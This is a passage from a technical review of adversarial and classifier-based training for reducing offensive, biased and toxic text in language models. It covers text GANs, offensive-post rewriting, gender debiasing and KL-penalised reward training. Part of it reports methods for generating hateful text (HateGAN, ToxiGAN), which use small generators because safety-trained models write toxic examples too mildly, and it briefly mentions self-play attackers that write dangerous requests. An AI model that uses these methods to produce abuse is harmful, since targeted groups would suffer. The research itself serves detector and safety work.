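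Lowering the temperature improves quality but reduces variety. Two models tested at a single temperature may differ only in how they balance the two, so the test does little to show which is better. Caccia and colleagues instead generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. The curves show which model produces better text at any given level of variety.

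Testing every published GAN in this way would have taken too many resources, so the researchers built their own from SeqGAN. They added later improvements that they could switch on or off, such as rewards for each token, a learned baseline and alternation with maximum-likelihood training. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each dataset. For the ordinary model, they used the same code with adversarial training turned off and ran only one-sixth as many trials.

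The first test was SeqGAN's synthetic oracle task. The GAN scores below come from the original papers. RankGAN's discriminator ranks texts instead of classifying them, LeakGAN passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator, and IRL uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the corpus.

| Method | Score under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
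| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinarily trained model scored worse than every GAN at temperature 1.0 but better than all of them at 0.4, without further training. It got its best score at 0.001, where it wrote a single sequence over and over. Caccia and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the probability that each generator assigns to new text from the oracle, which drops sharply if the generator can no longer write much of that text. On the two measures together, ordinary training beat the GANs at every level of variety. Cooperative training, an alternative that doesn't use reinforcement learning, matched ordinary training on this test but did worse on real text.

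For real news sentences, Caccia and colleagues measured quality with BLEU and variety with Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated sentences overlap with one another, so a high score means repetitive text. The table gives both scores for sequences of up to five words.

| Source of text | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human news text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
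| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beats LeakGAN in both quality and variety. It has much better quality than SeqGAN but less variety, so this row alone doesn't show which of those two is better. The full sweep shows that the ordinary model is, because it had better quality throughout when variety was equal. It also did better on the two perplexity tests that Zhao and colleagues had used, one for fluency and one for coverage. BLEU is still a poor measure of quality, and the ordinary model even outscores human text on it. Caccia and colleagues found that sentences were consistently good only at temperatures where BLEU was about twice that of human text.

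The researchers' own GAN did best with the settings that changed the pre-trained model least, which were the smallest learning rate and a lot of maximum-likelihood pre-training. The variety of the generator's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, which could look like progress on a test that measured only quality.

### How serious exposure bias is

Exposure bias should do the most damage in long texts, where errors have more room to build up. Caccia and colleagues found that ordinary training still outperformed GANs on news, their "long-text" task, and concluded that exposure bias does less harm than the difficulty of training a GAN on discrete tokens. But the longest of these news sentences had about 50 tokens, which gives errors little room to build up.

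He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect more directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They had an ordinarily trained model continue Wikipedia articles from either a human passage or one the model had written. If exposure bias were a serious problem, the continuations would be better after human text, and the gap would widen as the passage got longer. With passages of 20 to 60 tokens, scores for quality and variety differed by less than 1%, and the researchers saw no sign of errors accumulating. Shuffling the words of the human passage had a larger effect, about 6% to 10% on BLEU, but the model still went on to write fairly good text, which the researchers call self-recovery.

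Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, found more evidence of exposure bias. They trained one discriminator on text that a model had generated from its own previous tokens, and another on text in which the model had predicted each token from human-written context. The first discriminator identified machine text more accurately, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. But the second was also fairly accurate, so exposure bias explained only part of the difference between human and machine text.

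### Mode collapse and apparent safety

TextGAN's Self-BLEU of 0.96 indicates near-total mode collapse, with sentences that were almost copies of one another. The discriminator is meant to prevent this by giving lower scores to sentences the generator overuses, but the generator can settle on a few high-scoring sentences and move on to others by the time the discriminator rejects them. Scialom and colleagues link this cycle to a discriminator's tendency to forget. Their discriminator gave an average human-likeness score of 0.23 to the generator's current samples and 0.31 to samples from an earlier stage of training. To counter the forgetting, they used old samples for 1% of the discriminator's generated examples.

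A collapsed generator can look safe because its output has little variety. The four-sentence example shows this without any adversarial training. The initial generator wrote the harmful sentence H 20% of the time, and the table shows what happens if only the temperature changes. For simplicity, the example applies the temperature to whole sentences instead of tokens.

| Sentence | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.25 |
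|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.723 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.229 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| H | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.045 |

The rate of harmful output falls from 20% to 4.5%, although harm is not a factor in the calculation. The harmful sentence H becomes rarer only because A and B were already more common, and the harmless sentence C almost disappears for the same reason. If a prompt made H the most likely reply, a lower temperature would make it more frequent.

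Adversarial training tends to reduce variety, which could itself explain a fall in harmful output. A fair test would compare the GAN with the original model, sampled at a temperature that gives equal variety. If both produced the same amount of harmful text, the discriminator would have provided no safety benefit beyond what changing the temperature could achieve.

### ScratchGAN

Most text GANs began with maximum-likelihood training and then added a short adversarial stage. ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, skipped the first stage. Its generator started from random parameters and learned only from the discriminator's scores, although both networks used word representations pretrained on other text.

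After each token, the discriminator estimated the probability $D$ that a human had written the text so far. The generator received a reward of $2D - 1$ for that token, so rewards ran from −1 to 1. These per-token rewards gave the generator useful feedback even when the finished sentence was obviously artificial. Later rewards also counted, but at a discount. In the best setting for news, a reward three tokens later counted for only about 1% as much as an immediate one. A penalty for an insult would therefore have very little effect on the choice of an early word that led to it.

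Large batches helped most, because averaging over 512 or 768 samples reduced the noise in the policy gradient. Measures to stop the discriminator from memorising its training data also helped. Training with the Wasserstein distance failed, as did updating the discriminator five times for each generator update. The final training method was stable, with no mode collapse in 50 runs from different random starting points.

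The researchers converted real and generated sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distance between the two collections. ScratchGAN scored 0.015 on news, compared with 0.084 for a SeqGAN-style system without pre-training, and did slightly better than ordinary training. But this measure is not very sensitive to word order, and the generated sentences were often garbled, such as one that began "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game".

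Ordinary training scored a perplexity of 42 and ScratchGAN 154 (lower is better). That test favours ordinary training, which optimises perplexity directly, but the ordinary model's samples were also more diverse on a separate test. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable overall, while Caccia and colleagues cite the same study as further evidence that ordinary training works better. ScratchGAN showed that a discriminator alone can teach a generator to write recognisable sentences, but its results gave no reason to prefer that method.

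### TextGAIL and ColdGANs

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, blamed earlier failures on unreliable discriminators and tried to solve the problem with models pre-trained on a large amount of text. The generator was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator started from RoBERTa, a model of similar size.

An ordinary discriminator evaluates one text at a time and soon becomes so confident that its scores are no longer informative. TextGAIL's contrastive discriminator receives a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and estimates how real each is relative to the other. The generator's reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to its text.

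The generator learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that limits the size of each update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a text under the updated generator divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat R$ be its reward relative to the average. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat R,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat R\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the given range. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a text with an above-average reward gives no further incentive once its probability has risen by 20%. One misleading score can therefore do only limited damage. Wu and colleagues also mixed human texts with a fixed high reward into the generator's training data. These made up 30% of the data at first and less as training went on.

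In a human evaluation with 500 judgements per task, raters compared TextGAIL with GPT-2 after ordinary training on the same data.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentences from three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% |

TextGAIL had a clear advantage on the two tasks with a prompt, where it also scored higher on automatic tests of quality and variety. It had no significant advantage on the other two. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's scores are less reliable for longer texts. The news sentences averaged 27 words, while the outputs for the prompted tasks averaged about 11.

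The gains depended on several parts working together. Without PPO, training diverged and perplexity rose from 14.85 to 111. Without the human texts, perplexity reached 133. SeqGAN's method failed with the same kind of pre-trained models. The discriminator's accuracy also came largely from pre-training. It picked the sensible ending of a story 79.1% of the time, while a version without pre-training managed 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The generator's output was still far from matching human text. A separately trained detector was 77% accurate on TextGAIL's story endings, compared with 94% for ordinary training and the 50% that a perfect match would give.

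Scialom and colleagues focused on the texts the generator produces during training. At the usual temperature of 1, many samples contain an unlikely word that marks them as machine-written, so the discriminator is trained on few of the generator's most probable sentences. The discriminator gave those sentences an average human-likeness score of 0.76, almost as high as the 0.79 it gave human text. ColdGANs therefore sampled at lower temperatures during training and reweighted the samples to correct for the change.

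The GAN did worse than maximum-likelihood training with ordinary sampling, but with cold sampling it did better across a full temperature sweep on news sentences, which Scialom and colleagues believed was a first. The gains on practical tasks were small. For BART, a pre-trained model with 400 million parameters, BLEU on question generation rose from 22.68 to 23.05. Human ratings of the questions rose from 3.80 to 4.36 out of 5 for fluency but fell from 4.11 to 4.01 for answerability.

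Low-temperature sampling works better for improving fluency than for suppressing rare harmful text. At a temperature of 0.2, applied to whole sentences, a sentence that was 500 times less likely than another becomes about 30 trillion times less likely. The reweighting corrects the average gradient in principle, but it cannot penalise a harmful sentence that never appears in a batch.

### The cost of writing during training

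Ordinary training uses existing human text, so a model like GPT-2 can predict every token of a 500-token passage in one parallel pass. A GAN's generator has to produce its own text, which takes 500 passes for a passage of that length because each token depends on the ones before it. Storing intermediate results keeps the computation in each pass small, but the passes still cannot run at the same time. The discriminator then has to score the text, and it also needs training.

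To reward individual tokens, SeqGAN has the generator complete every unfinished version of a text. With five completions each, evaluating a 500-token passage requires generating about 624,000 extra tokens. ScratchGAN avoided this by having the discriminator score unfinished text, and TextGAIL by giving one reward to the whole text. In *Adversarial Text Generation via Sequence Contrast Discrimination*, Wang and Wan (2020) replaced the reward with a discriminator that rewrites each text, changing realistic text less. The generator learns to reduce the difference between its text and the rewritten version.

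On image captions at temperature 1, Wang and Wan's system beat ordinary training on both quality (BLEU of 0.251 against 0.189) and variety (Self-BLEU of 0.313 against 0.408, where lower means more varied). However, Caccia and colleagues reported a Self-BLEU of 0.42 for human captions, so the system's captions were more varied than the human ones it was supposed to match.

Finding settings that work takes more computation, as the 300 trials by Caccia and colleagues show. Even a single ScratchGAN run took one to five days on one graphics processor, for a small recurrent network that wrote one sentence at a time. Using a harm classifier in design 2 or 3 doesn't avoid the computation needed for generation, because the classifier also scores text that the generator has to write first. Researchers accepted this computational burden when they returned to co-training, starting in 2023, with much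 larger models.

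## Adversarial training aimed at offensive, biased and hateful text, 2018 to 2026

None of the text GANs in the comparisons of 2018 to 2021 was trained on a corpus chosen for harmlessness, but in the same years a few researchers aimed adversarial training at offensive or biased text. The earliest of them trained models to rewrite offensive posts as inoffensive ones, an easier task than writing from scratch.

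### Rewriting offensive posts

In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018) had a set of offensive posts and a set of inoffensive ones, with no link between individual posts. They knew of no collection that paired offensive posts with polite versions, the obvious data for training a rewriter.

An adversarial method for this situation already existed. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, had built it to turn negative reviews into positive ones and the reverse. An encoder compresses a sentence into numbers that should capture its content but not its style, and a generator writes the sentence out again in a chosen style. A reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises the system if a sentence written back in its own style comes out changed. There is also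 a discriminator for each style. When the two styles are offensive and inoffensive, one discriminator learns to tell genuine inoffensive posts from offensive posts that the generator has rewritten. The encoder and generator minimise

$$L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,(L_{\text{adv},1} + L_{\text{adv},2})$$

where each $L_{\text{adv}}$ is one discriminator's error, which that discriminator trains to reduce.

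For offensive posts, this method applies design 1 to rewriting, with the inoffensive posts as the reference corpus. Shen and colleagues avoided the noisy policy gradient by feeding the generator blends of words at a temperature of 0.001 and giving the discriminators the generator's hidden states instead of its words.

These discriminators compare groups of sentences. They test whether rewritten posts look like inoffensive posts in general, so a rewriter could satisfy them by answering an insult with a fluent remark about something else. Melnyk and colleagues added a cycle-consistency loss, an idea from image GANs, to keep the content. Their system rewrites an offensive post $x$ as an inoffensive post $\hat{x}$, translates $\hat{x}$ back into offensive language, and checks how probable the original post was:

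$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_G(x \mid \hat{x}, \text{offensive})\big]$$

Suppose the original post uses an expletive to call something a circus. If the system rewrites it as "what a big circus this is", converting that back into offensive text has a good chance of recovering the original. The loss is high if the rewrite is "have a nice day", because it no longer mentions a circus. Training applies the same check to inoffensive posts that the system has made offensive.

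They also replaced the adversarial discriminators with a single classifier that cooperates with the generator. The classifier learns to recognise offensive language from the original posts, and the generator learns to write posts that the classifier labels inoffensive. The classifier also trains on the rewritten posts, using the label the generator was aiming for, so a post rewritten to be inoffensive counts as an example of inoffensive text, whereas a GAN's discriminator would learn to catch it. The generator and classifier are therefore trained to lower the same total loss, which has two reconstruction terms and three classification terms. Melnyk and colleagues report that combining this classifier with the cycle loss gave more stable results.

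As in design 3, the classifier keeps learning from new output, but here nobody checks the labels. If the generator leaves an insult in place, the classifier trains on it as an example of inoffensive writing, and only the original posts can correct that error.

The training data came from Twitter (58,642 offensive and about 2 million inoffensive tweets) and from political discussions on Reddit (224,319 offensive and about 7.1 million inoffensive sentences). An existing hate-speech classifier was used both to label all of it and to evaluate the results.

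| Data | System | Judged inoffensive | Content preserved (maximum 1) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Adversarial discriminators | 87.66% | 0.894 | 93.59 |
| Reddit | Cooperating classifier | 99.54% | 0.933 | 115.75 |
| Twitter | Adversarial discriminators | 95.36% | 0.891 | 90.97 |
| Twitter | Cooperating classifier | 99.63% | 0.947 | 162.75 |

The cooperative system left far fewer offensive posts and kept more of the original content, but its text was less fluent. It often replaced expletives with the same harmless word, producing "what big century are you living in?" and "you 're big pathetic", the second of which is still an insult. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can only handle offence that lies in particular words, and will fail when someone uses ordinary words offensively.

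The table cannot show whether cooperation was better than opposition, because the cooperative system also had the cycle loss and an attention mechanism, which lets the generator refer back to each word of the source. A further experiment on Twitter removed both. Without them, 100% of the cooperative system's posts were judged inoffensive, but content preservation fell to 0.876 and perplexity rose to 752. The adversarial system, which also had neither, scored 0.891 for content preservation and 91 for perplexity. In this closer comparison, the cooperating classifier was better at removing offence, but the adversarial discriminators were much better at keeping the text natural. That fits their design, since only the discriminators reward resemblance to real posts.

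The adversarial system did worse in a second test. Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020), in *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, retrained it on Reddit comments from 2019 and counted a rewritten comment as clean if it contained none of 1,580 listed words. Only 65.0% of the rewritten comments were clean, and their perplexity was 748, compared with 458 for the original comments. Deleting the listed words made every comment clean and preserved far more of the text, with a BLEU score of 81.3 against the system's 18.3. However, the deletions left broken sentences, with a perplexity of 1,260.

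Tran and colleagues also built a system without adversarial training. It borrows the grammatical pattern of similar inoffensive sentences, fills the gaps with a pre-trained language model and corrects the result with another. Its output was scored automatically as clean 99.6% of the time, with a perplexity of 449. But automatic scores near 100% are weak evidence that a rewriter is usable. When three people rated 100 of the system's sentences, only 46% were clean, faithful to the original and grammatical. An earlier system whose output was scored as clean 99% of the time met all three conditions in only 7%.

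More recent work on the task uses reinforcement learning. *Text Detoxification* (2025) applies supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several outputs for the same prompt.

### Removing gender bias from replies

A dialogue model generates its own replies, so this task is closer to the original proposal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, tried to stop such a model from treating men and women differently. In their example, an ordinary model receives a message about someone who wishes he could step onto a sports team's floor and replies, "I'm sure he's going to be a great guest." When "he" is changed to "she", the model replies, "I'm sure she's a little jealous."

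The Debiased-Chat system allows reasonable gender features, such as the word "actress", and targets biased ones, such as "jealous". Biased features include insults, emotional language and stereotyped words associated with one gender.

The first stage trained a separate network to tell these features apart. Liu and colleagues collected utterances that mention only men or only women, then discarded any that were offensive or strongly emotional, or that contained words about careers or family. This left 288,255 utterances from Twitter that revealed gender with relatively little bias. An autoencoder learned to compress each one into 200 numbers for gender and 800 for everything else.

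Four small discriminators enforce the split. One predicts gender from the gender list, and the autoencoder is trained to make that prediction easier. Another predicts gender from the second list, and the autoencoder is trained to make that prediction no better than chance. The other two predict the remaining words of the utterance, which should be possible from the second list but not from the gender list. The published formula for the penalty meant to keep gender out of the second list appears to have the wrong sign, because it has the autoencoder minimise the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which would make the prediction more certain.

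The separation worked only partly. On Twitter, a new classifier could identify the gender 97% of the time from the gender list and 68% from the second list. The second figure shows that a good deal of information about gender had leaked, though Liu and colleagues describe it as slightly better than guessing. On Reddit, the figure for the second list was 60%.

In the second stage, this network splits the dialogue model's own replies into the same two lists. Because it learned what reasonable gender features look like from relatively unbiased text, a word like "jealous" should end up in the second list. If the dialogue model uses that word mainly about women, a discriminator can learn to guess the gender from it. After ordinary pre-training, each round of training has three parts:

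1. The discriminator for the second list trains for two steps to guess the gender from newly generated replies.
2. The dialogue model trains for two steps on the sum of three losses. The first is the maximum-likelihood loss on human replies. The second is low when the gender list identifies the gender correctly, and the third is low when the discriminator for the second list can only guess.
3. The dialogue model trains for one step on human conversations that don't mention gender, to preserve its general ability.

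The two models train together as in design 1, but the discriminators detect gender instead of comparing replies with a reference corpus. Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass back through the words. Training stops when the model passes a fairness test, and the final evaluation uses the same kind of test.

The evaluation used 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gender words. These are the results on Twitter.

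| Measure | Original, about men | Original, about women | Debiased-Chat, about men | Debiased-Chat, about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 17.5% | 22.3% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Positive replies | 12.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Negative replies | 0.37% | 1.87% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Family words per reply | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |

The gaps shrank on every measure. The difference in positive replies was still statistically significant on Twitter, while no significant difference remained on Reddit.

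Offensive replies also became less common overall, but the adversarial losses don't penalise offence itself, so a model that insulted everyone equally would satisfy them. One baseline, which pushed the model's internal representations of male and female words together, passed the fairness test perfectly while giving offensive replies much more often than the original model. On Reddit, it replied offensively to 48.1% of messages about men and the same share of messages about women, up from 21.3% and 27.3%.

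Liu and colleagues judged reply quality by automatic measures alone. On Twitter, the overlap with human replies barely changed for single words (BLEU rose from 7.4 to 7.7) and fell slightly for three-word sequences (from 1.00 to 0.87). The share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, rose from 2.9% to 3.5%. The sample replies are less reassuring. The model answered a message about a sick boy with "He is a very handsome man", and when the message was about a sick girl, it wrote twice that she was a beautiful woman. The training encourages replies that reveal gender through words such as "handsome" and "beautiful", and the model used these words even when they did not suit the conversation.

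### Learning how much each score should count

A system for suppressing harm usually has to balance a harm score against a fluency score. In 2024, researchers at China Mobile tried to learn this balance instead of setting it by hand. They kept GPT-2 frozen and trained a small network to add a correction, called a bias, to its logits.

The scoring model combined a sentiment classifier with a measure of fluency, and the weight of each depended on the preceding text. For example, a sentence needs less added positive sentiment after "it is great" than after "it is". The sentiment classifier and the fluency model stayed fixed, as in design 2. Training adjusted only the weights so that real examples would score higher than generated ones, which is closer to design 1. The correction network was trained by policy gradient on the resulting score and by maximum likelihood on the real examples.

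For the main experiment, those examples were 1,000 positive passages written by ChatGPT. The scoring model helped a little. When the researchers removed it and trained on the passages by maximum likelihood alone, positive sentiment fell by 4.6% on the system's own classifier and 6.8% on an independent one, and a measure of variety fell by 8.5%. In a second experiment, they trained a Chinese version of GPT-2 to write soothing replies to customer complaints, but the only evidence they gave was a handful of sample replies.

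Neither target is a good substitute for harmlessness, since dangerous advice can be cheerful or soothing. The experiments do show that adversarial training can steer a frozen language model through a small added network. If the method were applied to harm, however, the learned weights could give the harm classifier little influence in contexts where the training examples made it seem unnecessary.

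### Training generators to write hate

Some researchers have used the same method to generate toxic text for training hate speech detectors, because real examples are scarce. In one widely used collection of 24,783 tweets, only 1,430 are labeled "hate". Cao and Lee (2020), in *HateGAN*, trained a generator to write more hateful tweets.

Their system extends SeqGAN with a second score. For a tweet $x$, the reward is

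$$r(x) = D(x) + \sigma\, T(x)$$

where $D$ is a co-trained discriminator's estimate that the tweet is real, $T$ is a fixed classifier's score for toxicity and attacks on identity, and $\sigma$ sets the balance. The system thus combines designs 1 and 2, with the harm score pointing the wrong way for the proposal. Changing the plus sign to a minus would reward realistic tweets that are not hateful. The corpus would have to change too, because Cao and Lee trained on four collections that contained thousands of hateful and abusive tweets, and the discriminator would reward the generator for resembling those.

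The researchers added the generated tweets to the training data of three kinds of detector and tested each on two collections. The main measure was the F1 score for hate, which is high only if a detector finds most of the hateful tweets without flagging many others. It rose by about five points on average, but one of the six results was a 12-point gain and the other five averaged 3.6. Repeating the existing hateful tweets until the classes balanced gave a higher F1 score for hate in all six comparisons, but somewhat lower accuracy across all classes. Some of the generated tweets were barely coherent strings of slurs, such as one about making "a statement every night".

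*ToxiGAN*, from January 2026, generates synthetic abuse with small recurrent generators, one per toxic class. It uses a large language model only to write neutral sentences, because safety training interferes with producing toxic ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for toxic examples, the text was often too mild to be useful.

Each generator starts with maximum-likelihood training on real toxic text and then alternates between two kinds of update:

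- In a toxicity step, training moves the generator's sentences away from the neutral ones. A separate model converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and the loss is the similarity between a generated sentence and the closest neutral one.
- In an authenticity step, training raises the discriminator's estimate that the sentence is a real example of its class.

The two losses changed in size at different rates during training, so adding them with a fixed weight, though simpler, could let either one dominate. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, and after each round the system uses its scores to pick the most clearly neutral real sentences as examples for the language model.

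The four datasets covered racist and sexist tweets, gaming chat from Discord, posts from Twitter and Gab grouped by target, and Reddit conversations. To simulate a shortage of data, the researchers kept half of each training set and replaced the rest with synthetic text. The table gives the average F1 score for hate across the four datasets, for detectors based on two pre-trained models.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
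|---|---|---|
| Half the real data, nothing added | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Plus real examples translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Plus GAN text, without neutral sentences or toxicity steps | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Plus GAN text, with neutral sentences but no toxicity steps | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Plus text from the full system | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Plus the real toxic examples held back | 46.4 | 48.8 |

The full system did about as well as the real examples it replaced, but the ordinary adversarial set-up in the third row gained only 0.3 and 0.6 points over adding nothing. Most of the improvement depended on the neutral sentences and the steps that used them. The full system also had only a small lead over simpler alternatives, and one of these, translating tweets into German and back, did better on the collection of racist and sexist tweets.

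*ToxiGAN* describes mode collapse as a generator settling on one narrow kind of abuse. The generator can also drift back towards neutral language. Alternating the updates is meant to counter both problems, and the researchers report smoother training curves and detectors that improved on average. This evidence is indirect, since a detector can improve even if the added examples cover only some kinds of abuse. Drift towards neutral language would be useful if the goal were to suppress harmful text, but mode collapse would still be a problem.

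*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) also improves a detector, a guardrail classifier that screens text in several languages. The generator produces new versions of labelled examples and trains on those the classifier gets wrong. The classifier then trains on the correct labels. The classifier keeps learning about harm, as in design 3, but the generator is rewarded for fooling it, so the generator doesn't learn to write harmless text.

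### How many direct tests there are

A direct test of the proposal would train a generator to avoid harmful text while continuing to train the discriminator or harm classifier that scores it. Many systems come close. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) trains a generator to swap the gender in a text, but freezes the discriminator during that training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) and *MAGIC* (2026) train an attacker that writes dangerous requests and a defender that answers them against each other, but use existing models such as Qwen3Guard to classify text as harmful.

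Three published systems appear to qualify:

- The adversarial rewriter by Shen and colleagues qualifies when trained on offensive posts, as Melnyk and colleagues and Tran and colleagues did. It is the only one of the three that follows design 1 with an inoffensive reference corpus.
- The cooperative rewriter by Melnyk and colleagues qualifies if the definition includes a classifier that learns from unchecked labels.
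- The system by Brown and colleagues qualifies only loosely, because its co-trained discriminator did not judge offensiveness.

All three systems date from 2020 or earlier, and none used a generator more capable than GPT-2.

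## Training a generator on the scores of a fixed harm classifier, 2019 to 2026

While a few groups still applied adversarial training to offensive text, others turned to the simpler design 2, in which a fixed harm classifier supplies the reward. Only the generator changes during training, so researchers don't have to balance its updates against a discriminator's, and a given text gets the same score throughout.

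Design 2 usually needs a KL penalty to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues used one in 2019 to train GPT-2 on people's choices between continuations, and several later toxicity studies used the same method.

### The solution under a KL penalty

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the model writes text $x$ before training, $p(x)$ the probability afterwards, and $r(x)$ the reward. With a penalty of weight $b$, training tries to maximise

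$$\sum_x p(x)\, r(x) \;-\; b \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new model and the original. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}$$

where $Z$ is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = b \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + b \log Z$. When this replaces $r(x)$ in the objective, $p_0$ cancels and leaves

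$$b \log Z \;-\; b \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, so it is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise. The best generator is therefore $p^*$, which multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

If a classifier scores the four sentences for harmlessness between 0 and 1, and the reward is the logarithm of the score, then the factor is the score raised to the power $1/b$.

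| Sentence | Score | Before training | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.477 | 0.341 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.378 | 0.439 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.131 | 0.221 | 1 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.013 | almost 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the generator writes only C, although A and B are also harmless and the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.99 means very little. A penalty of weight 1 roughly preserves the balance between the harmless sentences but leaves H at 1.3%. A weight of 0.1 nearly eliminates H but makes B more common than A. A weight of 0.5 would work better than either, with H at 0.07% and A still the most common. This is an easy case, though, because H scores much lower than the other sentences.

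When $b = 1$ and the score is the true probability that a text is harmless, $p^*$ is the original model's output distribution conditioned on the text being harmless, by Bayes' rule. A program could produce the same distribution without training by keeping each of the original model's texts with a probability equal to its score. In the example, it would discard about a quarter of them. Training the model to produce this distribution directly avoids generating texts that would then be discarded.

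Policy-gradient training may not reach the result the formula gives, especially if the harmful text is too rare to appear in a batch.

### Using the classifier while the model writes

*GeDi* applies the same reweighting one token at a time, without training the generator. It uses a second, smaller language model trained to write either toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a label placed in front. For each possible next token, the program compares how probable the text with that token added would be under the two labels, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text is non-toxic. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes two runs of the small model, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token.

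The program then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this probability raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales. With $\omega = 1/b$, this applies the formula above to single tokens. It isn't exactly equivalent, because the small model scores only the text so far and the rescaling happens at every step.

On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters gave text from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters an average of 1.45. Guidance from two versions of the small model lowered the average to 1.17 and 1.13 without lowering ratings of linguistic quality. It also raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, a delay that recurs whenever the model writes, whereas training happens only once. Leaving the generator untrained doesn't protect against a classifier's mistakes, because a large $\omega$ makes the output depend on the classifier as heavily as a small $b$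 does.

### A classifier from a comic strip

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) started from a classifier that Frazier and colleagues had trained in 2019 on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus misbehaves and Gallant sets a good example. The classifier labels descriptions of behaviour as "normative" or "non-normative". The non-normative category is much wider than toxicity and includes murder, theft and rudeness, even when the wording is polite.

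The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on several text collections. Each model then wrote continuations, the classifier labelled each sentence, and a non-normative label increased the training loss. The comic-trained classifier worked poorly on everyday stories, so they trained a new one on their own labels. For toxic comments, they used a toxicity classifier. They used no KL penalty and relied on the ordinary word-prediction loss to keep the text coherent.

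The published loss formula multiplies the word-prediction loss on a non-normative sentence by a factor above one. If the target words are the ones the model generated, minimising that loss would make the sentence more likely, so the formula presumably leaves out part of what the researchers did.

The table gives the share of continuations that crowd workers judged non-normative or toxic.

| Training text | Before | After | Relative reduction |
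|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% |
| Plot outlines | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% |
| Science-fiction summaries | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% |
| Toxic comments only | 57.0% | 30.7% | 46% |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments | 33.0% | 28.8% | 13% |

The first two rows used only about 50 sentences per model. The last row used 200, but its gap is so small that it could easily be chance. Perplexity hardly changed for the three story collections but rose by 14% and 19% for the toxic comments, so those models lost some fluency.

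The classifiers' labels matched the crowd workers' on 81–90% of generated sentences. Peng and colleagues found that the classifiers were less accurate on generated sentences than on sentences from the original collection for all five kinds of text they tested. For science fiction, non-normative continuations fell by 55% according to the classifier's labels, but by only 31% according to the crowd workers'. The classifier also labels one sentence at a time, so it can miss behaviour that is objectionable only in context, and its standard of good behaviour comes from mainstream American culture.

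### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Many later studies used *RealToxicityPrompts* as a common test. It took sentences from web pages, sampled evenly from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. This produced about 100,000 prompts, of which some 22,000 are toxic. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, scores them all.

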